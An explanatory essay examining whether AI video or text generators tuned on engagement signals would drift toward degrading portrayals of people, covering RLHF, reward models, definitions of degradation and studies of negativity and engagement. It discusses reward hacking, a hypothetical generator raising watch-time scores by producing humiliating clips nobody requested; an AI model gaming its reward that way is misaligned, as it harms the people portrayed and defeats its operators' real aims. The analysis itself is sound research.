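# Would generative media tuned on engagement signals drift toward degrading portrayals of people?

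## The question and the argument behind it

Generative media are text, images, audio or video that an AI model produces. The people who run a model can tune it, which means changing what it produces in response to a score. The easiest score to collect is based on engagement, which is what audiences click, like, share and keep watching. One worry is that tuning on engagement would push a model toward degrading portrayals, which present a person or group as having lower standing than others, for example by humiliating or dehumanising them.

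A hypothetical company runs a video generator that makes 100 clips a day and posts them to a feed. Each night a program adds up the seconds viewers spent on each clip and adjusts the generator so that the next day's clips resemble the ones people watched longest. Nobody at the company wants cruelty, but nobody has written a rule against it. On the first day, 60 of the clips show people, and three of those humiliate someone, such as a waiter who drops a tray while the whole restaurant jeers. A year later, 30 in every 60 clips of people might humiliate someone. The number might also still be three, or have fallen to none, because clips of baking and near misses on motorways held viewers' attention better.

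Parts of this set-up already exist. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) announced a feed of AI-generated videos that would become more personalised over time. By February 2026, Meta was testing it as a standalone app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). OpenAI had a rival app, Sora, until April 2026. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists views, likes, comments and remixes among the signals the company might use to choose which finished clips a person saw. The imagined company goes further and uses such signals to change the generator itself. When Sora launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Sora 2* that it was easy to imagine everyone ending up in "an RL-optimized slop feed" (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward). He also saw many ways in which people might use the app for bullying. The question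 here combines these two concerns, since it is about whether optimisation could produce degrading portrayals even when no user asks for them.

### Signals, scores and what people want

An engagement signal is a recorded audience action used to measure success. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, include clicks, likes, comments and shares, as well as continuous measures such as watch time. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, explain that these behaviours are collected because people think they correlate with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. The correlation can fail. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that a person may reply to a post out of anger or watch an addictive video out of temptation.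 Similarly, a viewer who winces through a video of a waiter being humiliated adds as much watch time as one who enjoys it.

A stated preference is what people say they want to see when asked. Economists contrast it with a revealed preference, which an observer infers from choices, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) applies the same contrast to recommender systems, the programs that pick items for a feed. Neither is a fully reliable guide to what a person wants. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024) proposes a further standard, the considered preference, which is what someone would choose with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. In practice, data on stated preferences is scarcer than data on revealed ones. The imagined company gets watch time from every view, whereas platforms,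 as Cunningham and colleagues note, survey only a small fraction of users.

A reward model is trained to predict a score, such as the share of people who will click. Its predictions replace real audience reactions during training, because a generator may produce far more clips than any audience could watch. The generator therefore learns from predictions of what viewers will do, including any that are wrong.

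Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known procedure built on a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they score new outputs from the language model with the reward model and adjust the language model toward higher scores. This last step normally includes a KL penalty, a term that keeps the tuned model close to the original. Tuning on engagement keeps most of this procedure but replaces the raters' judgements with audience behaviour. Lambert discusses a version of this for chatbots, with signals such as asking for a new answer, closing the tab or sending an angry message. Lambert thinks this might bring training closer to what users want, but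 would also make a strong optimiser more likely to exploit the reward.

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its measured score in ways that fail the score's purpose. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, distinguish a true objective that nobody can observe from a proxy reward that a program can compute. Hacking occurs when training shifts a model toward outputs that raise the proxy while lowering the true objective. For instance, an image generator rewarded for legible text can end up putting huge lettering over its pictures. Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

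*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists social media feeds that promote emotionally extreme content to increase engagement as one example of reward hacking. A drift toward degrading clips would also be reward hacking if the company wanted satisfied viewers and used watch time as a rough measure of satisfaction. But if the company wanted watch time itself, to sell advertising, the generator would be working as intended, and the company would have much less reason to look for a fault.

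### Three ways to tune a generator

The most direct way to tune a model on engagement is to update its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame* quotes at length, expects this to be far more powerful than anything social media has done so far. TikTok has to get people to make videos, at some expense, and then work out which of a finite set to show to whom. Karpathy calls this "a very, very poor optimizer". He argues that a company can train a video-generating neural network directly to increase engagement, because a program can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the video. This argument omits a step, because the calculation can't be extended to the viewer's reaction. The company would also need either a reward model to represent the viewer or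 a training method that requires only the engagement score.

A company can also leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust the prompt or other inputs, such as a reference image or facts about the viewer. Software might write 50 prompts, keep the five whose clips people watched longest, write variations on those and repeat. Karpathy suspects that this process alone "may be a strong enough optimizer".

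In operator selection, people publish many AI-generated items and make more of whatever performs best, with the platform's payments serving as the score. This requires no change to the model and no special software. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) observes that platforms reward items based on watch time, clicks and shares, regardless of how they were made. YouTube requires creators to label realistic AI material but states that the label doesn't limit reach or eligibility for payment. Platforms also help with the analysis. In *Meta launches Creator Assistant AI for Facebook creators*, Stan (2026) describes a Meta tool that examines a creator's results and explains what works and why.

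The answer may differ among these methods, partly because some can change the output more than others. Weight updates can make the model frequently produce material that the original model almost never produced. A new prompt can only draw out what the model can already produce and does not refuse to make, so a generator that refuses to humiliate people may keep refusing whatever the engagement score. The operator can then switch to another generator.

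They also differ in who knows what is happening. In the imagined company's nightly loop, nobody has to look at a single clip. Operators usually have some idea of what they are posting. They may stop out of shame or fear for the account, or they may notice that cruel clips do well and start asking for them. "Drift" then becomes an awkward word, because it means a rise in a feature that nobody asked for. Some cases are also easier to detect than others. Anyone can read a prompt that calls for a jeering restaurant, but finding the same tendency in a large model's weights means sampling its output and counting the degrading clips. And if a company conditions the generator on each viewer, it might show humiliation only to the few who linger on it, so a modest average would hide some very ugly individual feeds.

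### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting a drift runs as follows:

1. Degrading portrayals draw more engagement than the alternatives a generator could make.
2. Systems optimised for engagement pick up that advantage.
3. A tuned generator will produce more of what has the advantage.
4. Nothing in the reward or around it cancels the advantage.

Therefore the share of degrading portrayals in the generator's output rises.

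Anyone who accepts all four premises must accept the conclusion, so a sceptic has to identify one that is false. Even if the argument fails, the share of degrading clips could still rise for another reason, such as users continuing to request them.

The first premise is a comparison, so whether it holds depends on what degrading content is compared with. Suppose viewers watch humiliating clips for 11 seconds on average, dog rescues for 14, and clips across the whole feed for 10. Humiliating clips become more common at first because they beat the average, then less common once dog rescues have pulled the average above 11. A feed of human-made posts contains a limited range of competing content, while a generator can also make things that nobody has filmed. So a finding that hostile posts beat friendly ones on some platform would support the premise without settling it.

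Even if degrading portrayals have a real advantage, it has to appear in the signal the system records, among the audience it serves, and clearly enough to stand out from the noise. It might appear in replies but not in watch time. Companies choose the signal and can change it, as YouTube did in 2012 when it moved from maximising clicks to a mix of clicks and watch time. The system may also learn to favour the wrong feature. If humiliating clips tend to be loud and full of close-up faces, it may pick up loudness and close-ups, and the generator may then make noisy clips that don't degrade anyone.

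The third premise covers the move from choosing content to making it. A ranking system can only promote the existing waiter clip, while a generator can make a hundred more like it by the next morning. However, a score can only reinforce something the generator has already tried. If earlier safety training keeps it from ever producing a clip of a waiter being jeered, no viewer watches one and no reward follows. A strong KL penalty also keeps the output near its starting point. How far a small advantage can grow over many rounds is a mathematical question, and the answer depends largely on the strength of that penalty.

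The last premise is harder to meet because existing feeds do not rank by engagement alone. Stray and colleagues describe ranking scores that combine predicted engagement with other signals, such as the credibility of a source. Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms give substantial weight to scores for quality, a category in which they include toxicity. OpenAI's rules for the Sora feed excluded hateful content, bullying and low-quality engagement bait, and the company also tried to block harmful clips before the model made them. There are also pressures outside the reward, since viewers may leave, advertisers may object and people who recognise themselves may sue. The premise holds only if all of these safeguards and pressures are missing or too weak. A partial safeguard can leave some of the problem in place, because if a filter catches only blatant humiliation, the generator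 can still be rewarded for milder humiliation that the filter just misses.

### What would count as an answer

In a direct test, researchers would give two similar audiences copies of the same generator, one tuned on an engagement signal and one left unchanged. Judges who don't know which copy made each clip would then count the degrading portrayals among the clips that show people. They would also need to record severity, since three mild clips in 60 give the same share as three vicious ones. The untuned copy is needed because audiences change over a year even without tuning. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* warns that when a system keeps learning from its users, it becomes hard to tell whether the system has learned more about them, they have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that raise the score.

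The answer is yes if, when engagement is the only reward, the share of degrading clips rises clearly more in the tuned copy for most signals, audiences and tuning methods. It is no if the share stays level or falls under the same conditions, most likely because something else holds attention better. The answer is conditional if the share rises under some conditions and not others, and it is useful only if it specifies the signal, audience, tuning method and safeguards. A share that stays flat only because a filter removes degrading clips also makes the answer conditional, since the tuning still favors such clips and the share would rise if someone switched the filter off.

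Nobody appears to have published such a test. The available evidence relies on indirect measures, such as hostile words in posts or the toxicity scores that software assigns to text, and these can miss degrading portrayals. For example, if a restaurant scene demeans a waiter but nobody swears, a toxicity score for the dialogue may not detect it.

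## What makes a portrayal of a person degrading

To count degrading clips, judges need a rule that includes the clip of the jeering restaurant but excludes a sympathetic film about a waiter's bad night. The working definition depends on the word "standing", which can mean either rank or the basic standing that people have however well or badly they do. A degrading portrayal attacks the basic kind. A race report that puts a runner last lowers her rank without degrading her. The philosopher Avishai Margalit makes this distinction in *The Decent Society* (1996), where he argues that social honour comes in degrees, that dignity is an honour everyone deserves equally, and that humiliation is an injury to dignity.

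### How a portrayal can lower someone's standing

Lukes (1997), in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, quotes Margalit's three forms of humiliation: treating people as beasts, machines or subhumans; taking away their basic control; and rejecting them from the "Family of Man". Lukes doubts that these add up to one concept. Margalit's examples include mocking army recruits who stammer, the poorhouse and a French school's ban on headscarves, and it is hard to name a single injury they share. Lukes also notes, and Margalit accepts, that it can be right to treat people as machines in an operating theatre or a sports contest. A training video that shows a patient as a set of organs does not degrade the patient, so Margalit's three forms work better as warning signs than as a test.

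Much the same is true of objectification, which means treating a person as a thing. *Objectification* (Nussbaum, 1995) identifies seven features: treating someone as a tool, as lacking self-determination, as passive, as interchangeable with others, as something one may break or break into, as property, and as something whose feelings don't count. Nussbaum leaves open how many of these are needed for objectification, and thinks some are harmless in the right setting. For example, she sees nothing wrong with using a lover's stomach as a pillow if he doesn't mind and she generally treats him as more than a pillow. It becomes a problem when one person treats another only or mainly as a tool. The restaurant clip treats the waiter this way, because the waiter's distress is there only for viewers to laugh at.

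Scholars of dehumanisation disagree about whether it is a way of thinking or a way of acting. *Dehumanization* (2006), a review of the psychology, divides it into likening people to animals and likening them to objects or machines. Smith (2025), in *Real Dehumanization*, reserves the word for the attitude of seeing others as less than human and so as having less intrinsic value. Someone can hold this attitude and still believe its targets have great powers, as the Nazis did when they imagined Jews conspiring to rule the world. A portrayal can therefore degrade people while making them look clever and dangerous.

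Killmister (2024), in *A Metaphysics of Dehumanization*, starts from what happens to the victims. She treats "human" as a social status with norms attached, such as the norm that a human death deserves some mark of respect. In her view, acts that erode a person's hold on that status dehumanise them, whatever the perpetrator thinks. She takes an example from the philosopher Lynne Tirrell's work on the Rwandan genocide. People who called Tutsis cockroaches did not have to believe it literally to spread the idea that Tutsis deserved to be treated like cockroaches.

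Some philosophers doubt that people often hold the attitude Smith describes. In Philosophy Talk's *Human, Subhuman, or Both?*, Smith describes their view, now associated with Kate Manne, that people who call others subhuman know their victims are human and are trying to degrade them. A 2021 review in The Hedgehog Review, *Who Do We Think We Are?*, mentions the related point that humiliating someone makes sense only if you see them as human. People judging clips don't need to settle this dispute, because a video that shows refugees as rats degrades them whether its maker believes the comparison or just wants to hurt them.

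The legal scholar Deborah Hellman comes closest to offering a usable test. She writes about discrimination, but her central idea, demeaning, also applies to images. *Deborah Hellman, When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, a review of her 2008 book, explains that demeaning someone means expressing that they are less worthy of concern and respect while having power over them. What an act expresses depends on the speaker, the context and the words.

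### Feelings, intentions and social meaning

These accounts differ most over whether to decide a disputed case by how the target feels, what the maker intended, or what the act means in the society where it happens.

*Humiliation, dignity and self-respect* defends the first answer. It defines humiliation as an actual threat to, or fall in, a person's self-respect, which keeps the concept close to psychology and free of metaphysical claims about human dignity. But this definition has the awkward implication that a fake sexual video of a woman would not humiliate her until she learned of it. In *The harm of humiliation*, Laing describes a man who is humiliated without feeling it, because he thinks everyone is laughing with him when they are laughing at him. Someone can also feel humiliated without being humiliated, if he thinks people are laughing at him when they are laughing with him. For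 Laing, humiliation lies in how a person appears to others, which seems right for a video. Margalit, too, asks whether people have a sound reason to feel humiliated, since someone may be paranoid or may claim the feeling for advantage.

Intention is also a poor test. Margalit sets the humiliator's intentions aside when judging institutions, and Hellman argues that a bad intention is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a distinction between people wrong. Laing adds that some humiliations have no humiliator, as when someone slips and falls in front of others. In the imagined company's nightly loop, nobody intends anything about the waiter, so none of the clips it produced would count as degrading if intention were the test.

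That leaves social meaning, which also has problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on discrimination describes a tourist who utters a slur without knowing what it means. If the word harms nobody and the tourist is not to blame, it is unclear why its conventional meaning alone would make saying it wrong. This is a good objection to a theory of wrongdoing but a weaker one to a rule for sorting clips, because the word is still a slur and a judge can count it as one without blaming the tourist.

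Lukes raises a more practical difficulty. People can read the same symbol in different ways, so an appeal to social meaning settles the easy cases but not the contested ones. Hellman holds that there is a correct reading, the one people would reach under ideal conditions of knowledge, and that everyone could be wrong about it. But the review notes that she says little about what those conditions are. Margalit suggests presuming in favour of the reading that vulnerable minorities give to gestures aimed at them. A study could follow this suggestion by including people from the group shown among its judges and by publishing how often the judges disagreed, since an average would hide the cases that most need a second look.

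### The definition and its neighbours

Whether a portrayal is degrading depends on its social meaning. It is degrading if an informed viewer, who knows its context and the conventions it draws on, would conclude that, as a whole, it presents a person or group as less worthy of concern and respect than other people. The target's feelings and the maker's intentions still count as evidence of that meaning.

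The words "as a whole" matter because an ending can change what a portrayal means. Laing discusses a scene in Proust in which a rival's friends laugh a timid young singer off the stage, and suggests that the singer could have escaped humiliation by singing well enough to win the audience over. Likewise, a clip that ends with the waiter taking a bow and the restaurant applauding him is about his nerve.

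Degrading material overlaps with several other kinds that people dislike or try to filter:

- **Negative:** A clip of a man crying over his flooded house is sad, and it can treat him with complete respect.
- **Critical:** A critic who calls a performance lazy is holding the actor to a standard, which is a way of taking the actor seriously.
- **False:** An invented report that a senator took a bribe may be defamatory without degrading the senator. Real footage of a confused patient who has wet himself does degrade him if someone posts it for laughs.
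- **Offensive:** Swearing and blasphemy offend many people while demeaning nobody. A racist joke may offend no one in a room where everyone shares the prejudice.
- **Violent:** A war film can mourn the people it shows dying. A clip that plays a stranger's death for comedy breaks the norm that Killmister describes.
- **Sexual:** Nussbaum argues that some forms of objectification are compatible with equality, respect and consent, and can even be a wonderful part of sexual life.

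### Five hard cases

An accurate report that a minister took bribes may end the minister's career, but it is not degrading in itself because it is about conduct. Lukes uses the term "ascriptive humiliation" only for mistreating people because of what they are, such as their sex or ethnic group, and not what they do. The report would be humiliating in this sense if it treated corruption as typical of the minister's ethnic group. It could also become degrading by dwelling on footage of the minister weeping in underwear during the arrest, even if the footage was accurate.

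**Harsh satire of the powerful.** A cartoon of a president as a pig at a trough uses animal imagery, but it isn't degrading under the definition here, because an informed viewer reads it as an accusation of greed in office. Hellman's power condition gives the same result, since a cartoonist has no power over a president. The two tests give different results if the cartoon shows a Black president as an ape. The cartoonist still has no power over the president, but the image is degrading under the definition here because it repeats an old claim about Black people as a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another difficulty for the power condition, from the philosopher Sophia Moreau. A male student can demean a female classmate by keeping her out of a study group because of her sex, though neither has power over the other. The definition here therefore treats power as part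 of the context, not as a requirement. Judges will still disagree about some satire. A video of the president crawling naked on a lead could be a comment on servility to a foreign government, or it could be made just for the spectacle.

A comedian who jokes about her own weight has chosen the joke and controls how she appears, and the audience laughs with her. Her consent largely settles whether the act degrades her, but the act could still degrade other people. Hellman (2020), in *Moreau’s Pluralism about Discrimination*, discusses the case of Wackenheim, who lost work when the authorities banned dwarf-tossing. Moreau thinks the ban may be justified because the practice can stigmatise people with dwarfism and encourage others to see them as objects, though she thinks Wackenheim still has a legitimate complaint about losing the work. By the same reasoning, the comedian's routine could demean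 fat people if it relied on the idea that they deserve contempt. If a generator copied her act without asking her, she would also no longer control the joke.

A sexualised fake of a real woman can degrade her even if it is flattering. The nearest case in Nussbaum is a *Playboy* item from April 1995, which printed photographs of the actress Nicollette Sheridan playing tennis with her skirt hiked up, over the caption "Why We Love Tennis". Nussbaum reads it as reducing a skilled player to a body for men's use, though the caption is cheerful and the photographs are real. A fake goes further because its maker invents the image as well as the way it is framed. Several of Nussbaum's features of objectification apply, since the maker uses the woman as a tool and ignores her choices and feelings. The sexualised images of real people that users made with the chatbot Grok belong in the same category.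 If a fashion model had consented by licensing her likeness for a swimwear advertisement, the same image might degrade nobody, so a judge sometimes can't decide from the image alone.

Nussbaum distinguishes a character who objectifies people from a text that does. In Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, two characters view their spouses as fine antiques, and the novel leads readers to condemn them for it. A villain who torments a servant therefore doesn't make a film degrading if the film leads viewers to side with the servant. On a feed, however, the whole work may last ten seconds. An operator who posts only the torment, with a caption mocking the servant, has made a new work that is degrading.

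### Real people, invented people and groups

A portrayal of an identifiable person can wrong that person. Laing rejects the idea that the harm lies only in the victim's pain, since ridicule the victim never discovers would then be harmless. He suggests that the harm has to do with people's need, as social animals, for connection with one another. A fake can damage a woman's connection with her friends and colleagues by changing how they see her, even if none of them mentions it to her.

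The waiter in the company's clip doesn't exist, so the clip can't injure his dignity or reputation. If it wrongs anyone, it most plausibly wrongs the real people whom viewers associate with him. Suppose a generator produces a clip of an invented immigrant who is too stupid to use a tap. Viewers recognise him as a member of a real group, and the joke depends on an existing belief that such people are backward. An informed viewer will therefore take it as a joke about real immigrants. AI-made racist videos can demean people for the same reason, even though every character in them is artificial.

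In this argument, whether a portrayal degrades people depends largely on how their group has been treated in the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts firing a woman for her sex with firing her for the number of syllables in her surname. Only the first sends a demeaning message, because employers have long treated women as inferior. Similarly, a clip calling people with long surnames stupid would puzzle viewers more than it would demean anyone.

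The main objection is that one character is not a claim about a group. Drama and comedy need fools and crooks from every background, and a rule against them would leave minorities with only admirable roles. This objection is often right for single works, but it is weaker for a generator, which produces enough clips for a pattern to appear. If 50 clips show burglars and 45 of the burglars are immigrants, each clip may not be degrading on its own, but together they present immigrants as criminals. Judges who look at clips one at a time would miss this, so they would also need to compare how often different groups appear in contemptible roles.

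A study should therefore report separate figures for identifiable people, invented individuals and groups, and allow one clip to count in more than one category. A rise confined to invented individuals with no group markers would still be a drift toward degrading portrayals, but a much less serious one than the same rise in sexual fakes of real women.

### What the available measures count

Each of the usual proxies for degradation captures only part of this definition. Toxicity software estimates how rude or hateful a text is. Measures of out-group animosity detect hostility toward a group that the speaker or audience doesn't belong to, such as a rival party. Some studies count negative words. Others measure populist rhetoric, which sets ordinary people against a corrupt elite, or sexualisation, usually identified by nudity or sexual poses.

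| Stand-in | Degrading portrayals it catches | Degrading portrayals it misses | Other material it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | Insults, slurs and threats | Polite contempt; humiliation shown without words | Friendly swearing; quotations of abuse |
| Out-group animosity | Open contempt for a rival group | Humiliation of individuals; mockery within a group | Angry but fair criticism of a rival party |
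| Negative words | Openly scornful descriptions | Sexualised flattery; cheerful ridicule | Sad news; accurate crime reports |
| Populist rhetoric | Portrayals of a whole class of people as enemies | Most personal humiliation; sexual fakes | Justified attacks on corruption |
| Sexualisation | Many sexual fakes | Any humiliation that isn't sexual | Consensual and respectful sexual material |

These errors matter most when a score changes. Suppose toxicity software flags 10 of a generator's 100 captions before tuning and 20 of 100 afterwards. If six of the flagged captions degrade someone each time, the score has doubled but the number of degrading captions among those flagged hasn't changed. The increase might just be more swearing. The score could also fall while portrayals became more degrading, if the generator replaced its insults with admiring sexual fakes of real women.

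## Do people engage more with negative portrayals of others?

The argument's first premise is that degrading portrayals draw more engagement than the other things a generator could make. Researchers have mostly tested the broader claim that people engage more with negative content of any kind. Negativity bias, the tendency to attend and react more to bad information than to equally strong good information, gives some reason to expect this, and it appears even in infants. But negative content such as news of a flood or a stock market crash doesn't degrade anyone, unlike a clip of a waiter being jeered.

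### Clicks on negative headlines

The best experimental evidence comes from Upworthy, an American website that specialised in viral stories. Its editors wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to visitors at random and recorded the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) obtained 22,743 of these tests, dating from January 2013 to April 2015, and analysed the 12,448 that compared different headlines. Those tests covered 53,699 headlines, which Upworthy had displayed about 205 million times. The researchers used a standard word list to count the positive and negative words in each headline.

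In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one negative word would lift the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three more clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared. Making a headline longer raised the click rate more than making it more negative.

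The results for particular emotions were more mixed. Words linked to sadness increased clicks, while words linked to joy or fear reduced them. Words linked to anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had expected both fear and anger to increase clicks. Moral language also reduced clicks, which is evidence against the view that condemnation always attracts them.

All the headlines in a test led to the same story, so the story itself can't explain the difference in clicks. But Upworthy's editors chose the words, so the negative headlines may also have been more specific or more intriguing, which might explain the difference. The researchers could adjust for length and reading difficulty, but not for every other difference in wording.

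*Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive*, by Matias, Munger and colleagues, reports that 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive, may not have assigned headlines properly at random. The problem ran from June 2013 to January 2014, within the period Robertson and colleagues studied. According to the Upworthy Research Archive (2024), seven teams that had published causal findings re-ran their analyses after learning of it. The figures given here come from the original analyses.

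### Sharing posts about political opponents

Hostility between political parties seems to have a much larger effect, though the evidence is correlational. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) analysed 2.73 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that referred to Democrats or Republicans, including politicians' names and labels such as "leftist". They also counted positive, negative and moral-emotional words, the last of which express both a moral judgement and an emotion. They estimated how shares changed with each extra word of a given type, controlling for factors such as an account's number of followers.

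Each additional word about the opposing side was associated with 67% more shares, compared with 14% more for a negative word, 10% more for a moral-emotional word, and 5% fewer for a positive word. Words about the poster's own side had no reliable association with shares. The increase for words about the opposing side was 99% in posts by members of Congress and 41% in posts by news outlets.

Mentions of an opponent are only a stand-in for degrading portrayals, since a mention need not be an insult. One of the most shared posts in the data announced that the House had impeached President Trump. Another told Americans that they needed to see Joe Biden's "latest brain freeze". The word count treats these posts alike, although the first reports an official act and the second invites people to laugh at an old man's lapse, which probably counts as degrading. The reactions do suggest that many readers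 were hostile, since each word about opponents went with roughly twice as many "angry" reactions. On news outlets' posts, it also went with two to three times as many "haha" reactions.

Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, did more to separate an article's tone from its target. They counted the Facebook and Twitter posts linking to each of 95,282 articles from the *Daily Mail*, the *Guardian*, the *New York Times* and the *New York Post*. Negative articles got 91% more posts. Negativity also increased sharing more when an article was mainly about the political side that the newspaper opposes. This held in seven of the eight combinations of newspaper and platform, though it was statistically clear in only five. So people seem to share attacks on opponents more than other news about them. But the word list used to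 measure negativity can't separate criticism of a politician's conduct from degradation.

Moral-emotional language has the longest record of replication. In 2017 Brady and colleagues reported that each moral-emotional word in a political tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, found 15% when they repeated the analysis on 849,266 messages and 12% when they pooled 27 studies by five laboratories. The effect therefore seems real but smaller than first reported. Burton, Cruz and Hahn, in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, raise the more basic objection that correlational statistics are poorly suited to data as noisy as social media posts. Pooling more correlations doesn't answer this objection, because a scandal may produce both angrier words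 and more retweets.

Even in politics, hostility doesn't always draw the most engagement. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (2025) compares posts by partisan accounts before and after Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race and the attempt to assassinate Trump, both in July 2024. For both parties, hostility to the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement. Immediately after these events, expressions of solidarity with one's own side predicted engagement much better than before.

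### Where positive content does better

Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, studied which of the 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page over three months in 2008 made the newspaper's most e-mailed list. Positive articles were more likely to make the list than negative ones, even after the researchers accounted for how prominently editors had displayed each article.

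Human raters also scored 2,566 of the articles for the emotions they evoked. A one-standard-deviation increase in anger raised an article's chance of making the list by 34%. The same increase in awe raised it by 30% and in anxiety by 21%, but in sadness it lowered the chance by 16%. Berger and Milkman suggest the difference is due to arousal, because awe, anger and anxiety stir people to act, which includes sending an article, whereas sadness leaves them passive.

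Two small experiments tested this idea. In one, 49 people read about a pork sausage company's new spokesman, who was either a farmer or, in the funnier version, a rabbi. Those who read the funnier version were more willing to share it (3.97 against 2.92 on a seven-point scale). In the other, 45 people read about an airline that damaged a band's guitars. Those who read that the airline smashed the guitars and refused to pay were more willing to share the story (5.71) than those who read that it dented them and offered to help (3.37). So making a story funnier or more infuriating can help it spread.

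Sad words in headlines increased clicks at Upworthy, but *New York Times* readers were less likely to e-mail sad articles. Anger had no clear effect on clicks but made readers considerably more likely to e-mail an article. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because reading is private, while sharing also shows other people who you are. The studies also measured emotion differently. The Upworthy study counted words in headlines, while the *New York Times* study asked raters about the article.

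The largest body of contrary evidence comes from *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025), which examined 6.08 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Poland, France and Spain. Negative posts got about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, but shares did not differ overall. For political posts, the gaps in reactions and comments were larger, at 17% and 18%. Results varied by country, but most showed either lower engagement with negative posts or no difference.

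Watson and colleagues, who also studied news on Facebook, measured a different behaviour, which may explain the apparent contradiction. They counted how often users posted links to articles, whereas Talaga and colleagues counted responses to the news organisation's own posts. The imagined company posts its own clips and records how viewers respond, so it is closer to the case Talaga and colleagues studied, where negativity didn't help. The two studies also covered different outlets and classified negativity differently, so the type of behaviour may not be the whole explanation.

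In *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures*, Schöne, Garcia and colleagues (2023) found that negativity increased retweets more for public figures than for ordinary users, and most for politicians. They compared 6,678 verified public figures with the same number of equally active ordinary users. They attribute the difference partly to follower counts, because people seem readier to share negative material from someone they have only weak ties to. An account that posts AI clips to a large audience of strangers also has weak ties to its viewers.

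The effect of negativity also varies by platform and audience. Watson and colleagues found that it increased sharing by 98% on Facebook but only 34% on Twitter, though they collected the two datasets differently. On Facebook, it also increased sharing more for articles from right-leaning papers than for those from left-leaning ones. For sports articles, negativity sometimes increased sharing and sometimes reduced it.

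### Which signals reward hostility

Much of the disagreement comes from treating engagement as one thing. The table sorts the findings by signal.

| Signal | What went with more of it | What went with less of it, or made no clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Negative and sad words (Robertson and colleagues) | Joyful, fearful and moral words reduced clicks; angry words made no clear difference |
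| E-mailing an article | Awe, anger, anxiety and a positive tone (Berger and Milkman) | Sadness reduced it |
| Shares and retweets | Mentions of opponents (Rathje and colleagues); moral-emotional words (Brady and colleagues); links to negative articles (Watson and colleagues) | Negativity in news outlets' own Facebook posts made no overall difference (Talaga and colleagues) |
| Comments | Mentions of opponents (Rathje and colleagues) | Negativity in news posts reduced comments (Talaga and colleagues) |
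| Reactions | "Angry" and "haha" for mentions of opponents; "love" for mentions of one's own side (Rathje and colleagues) | Negativity in news posts reduced the total (Talaga and colleagues) |
| Watch time | None of these studies measured it | None of these studies measured it |

Hostile posts most reliably draw shares, "angry" reactions and "haha" reactions, at least in politics. Warm posts draw "love" reactions, and either kind could draw comments. A company that adds up all reactions counts a furious viewer and a delighted one equally.

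How engagement is calculated can matter as much as which signal is used. *The Psychology of Virality*, Rathje and Van Bavel's review of research on what spreads, describes a study in which hostile tweets got more likes than other tweets but fewer likes per retweet. A low ratio of likes to retweets was also associated with disapproval from human judges. The hostile tweets probably got more likes because more people saw them. Tuning a generator on total likes might therefore reward hostility, while tuning it on likes divided by some measure of exposure might penalise it.

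The most serious gap is the missing evidence on watch time, the signal in the imagined company's nightly loop. Negative portrayals may or may not increase it. Rathje and Van Bavel note that people may dwell on content they dislike, much as drivers stare at a car crash. Viewers also watch in private, and sad or negative headlines did attract private clicks. But a small, unusually hostile minority may do most of the sharing of divisive political posts, while everyone who opens a video feed contributes watch time. If the advantage of negative content comes mainly from that minority, it could largely disappear when everyone's viewing counts.

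### From bad news to people who look bad

Much of this research concerns negative content in general, whether or not it shows anyone in a bad light. Talaga and colleagues deliberately counted reports of bad events, such as disasters, as negative. The *New York Times* articles that scored highest for anxiety were about falling share prices and house prices. The studies of political opponents are more relevant to this question because they concern people and parties, but they cover only one kind of target.

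Robertson and colleagues found that negative words raised clicks on headlines in a category they labelled "People". This is weak evidence that degrading portrayals attract clicks, because a headline can contain negative words and still be sympathetic to the person it describes. In one of their sample tests, which compared headlines for a story about a little girl choosing between drawings of children, the headline with the most clicks ended "It Still Crushed Me". "Crushed" is classed as negative in the study's word list, but the headline invites sympathy for the girl.

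Gossip is always about people, so it offers a closer comparison. Rathje and Van Bavel report that positive gossip is very rare and that gossip about moral wrongdoing spreads widely offline. However, gossip may spread partly because people use it to warn each other about someone they might have to deal with. These findings may not apply to an invented waiter spilling a tray, because the waiter is no threat to anyone and spilling a tray is not wrongdoing.

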